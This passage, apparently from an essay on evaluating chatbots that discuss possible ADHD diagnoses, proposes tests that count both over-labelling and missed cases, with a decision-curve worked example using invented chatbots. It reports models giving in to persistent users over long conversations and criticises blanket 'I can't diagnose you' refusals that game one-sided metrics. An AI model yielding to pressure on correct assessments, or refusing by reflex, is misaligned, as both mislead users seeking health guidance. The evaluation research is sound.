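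The objection is harder to answer for people whom doctors have dismissed. A woman who has heard for twenty years that she is just stressed may take a list of other explanations as one more dismissal. A model can ask about her childhood as carefully as it asks about stress, but she may still not feel heard.

The other objection is that this caution will make the model hedge constantly. That would also be harmful, because users can't tell a doubtful case from a clear one if every reply carries a warning. *Developing a Framework and Electronic Tool for Communicating Diagnostic Uncertainty* describes how false reassurance from doctors can delay a diagnosis and how alarming wording can cause needless anxiety. Vague hedging from a model can do either, depending on how the user reads it.

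To hedge usefully, a model should say once what is uncertain and what would settle it. *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians' communication of uncertainty* found eleven publications that advise clinicians to acknowledge uncertainty openly and explain the evidence, and three that advise adapting the amount of information to the patient. For some users, "it could be" is enough. When the evidence is strong, the model should drop most hedging and tell the user plainly that an assessment is worth the effort.

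### A test that counts both errors

The decision rule depends on the model's estimate of p, and even models that rank people about equally well can use very different thresholds for depression. Developers therefore need to test for both errors. Qin and colleagues' main measure counts only replies that are too certain, so a chatbot that answered every message with "I can't diagnose you" would score almost perfectly, though their separate rating of next steps could reveal some of its failings.

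A two-sided test could keep their three kinds of scenario and their five-level scale. Clinicians would decide in advance which levels the evidence justifies at each point. A reply above that range would count as over-labelling and a reply below it as a missed case. Some scenarios should involve people who never mention ADHD, such as a woman who has been inattentive all her life and thinks she is lazy. Asking a useful question should count as a correct response, and a simulated user should then answer it. Lee and colleagues already treat overpathologizing and dismissiveness as separate harms.

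Reporting the two error rates separately matters because models with similar overall scores can make opposite errors. In the prompted version of CARE-Bench, GPT-5.5 and Gemini Pro had fairly similar overall scores (50.3 and 46.9 out of 100). But GPT-5.5 recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases that didn't call for it and failed to recommend it in 5.5% of the cases that did. For Gemini Pro, the figures were 14.6% and 63.7%.

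Decision curve analysis combines the two errors without hiding the values behind them. For a threshold t and n conversations, it calculates

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

Suppose that ADHD fits the user in 20 of 100 test conversations, and that two invented chatbots name it as follows.

| | Correctly named | Wrongly named | Net benefit at t = 11% | Net benefit at t = 33% |
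|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 18 | 40 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Chatbot B | 12 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Never names ADHD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chatbot A does best if its wording is careful enough for the 11% threshold to apply. If it only says "this might be ADHD", the 33% threshold applies, and users would be slightly better off with a chatbot that never mentioned the disorder. Developers should therefore publish results for a range of thresholds.

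The test needs a separate part for long conversations. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presented the answer options of medical questions to 17 models one at a time. It measured whether a model kept a correct answer, whether it kept to "none of the above" when every suggestion was wrong, and whether it switched when the right answer appeared. On one set of questions, presenting the options in sequence lowered accuracy by an average of 16.4 percentage points and correct use of "none of the above" by 32.4. When models gave up "none of the above", they often accepted wrong suggestions about as readily as right ones.

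A test for diagnostic labels could use three sets of long conversations. In the first, a user without ADHD would insist that they have it, then propose autism and trauma instead. In the second, a user with good evidence of ADHD would keep playing it down. The model should keep its assessment in both. In the third, a decisive fact such as an old school report would come up late, and the model should change its assessment. Unlike in the ADHD experiment, the chatbot's own replies would stay in the conversation. The test should record whether the model gave in at any point, because small risks add up. A chatbot with a 5% chance of giving in to each message would get through 20 messages without giving in only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

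The hardest part is deciding which labels fit. Invented scenarios are easy to control, but whoever writes them decides the right answer. A better test would also use real people's accounts, written before a full assessment like the one at the Turin clinic and used with their consent. Clinic patients already suspect a disorder or have a doctor who does, so the researchers would also have to assess people who had never sought help. Otherwise, the test would leave out many of the cases that a cautious chatbot is most likely to miss.
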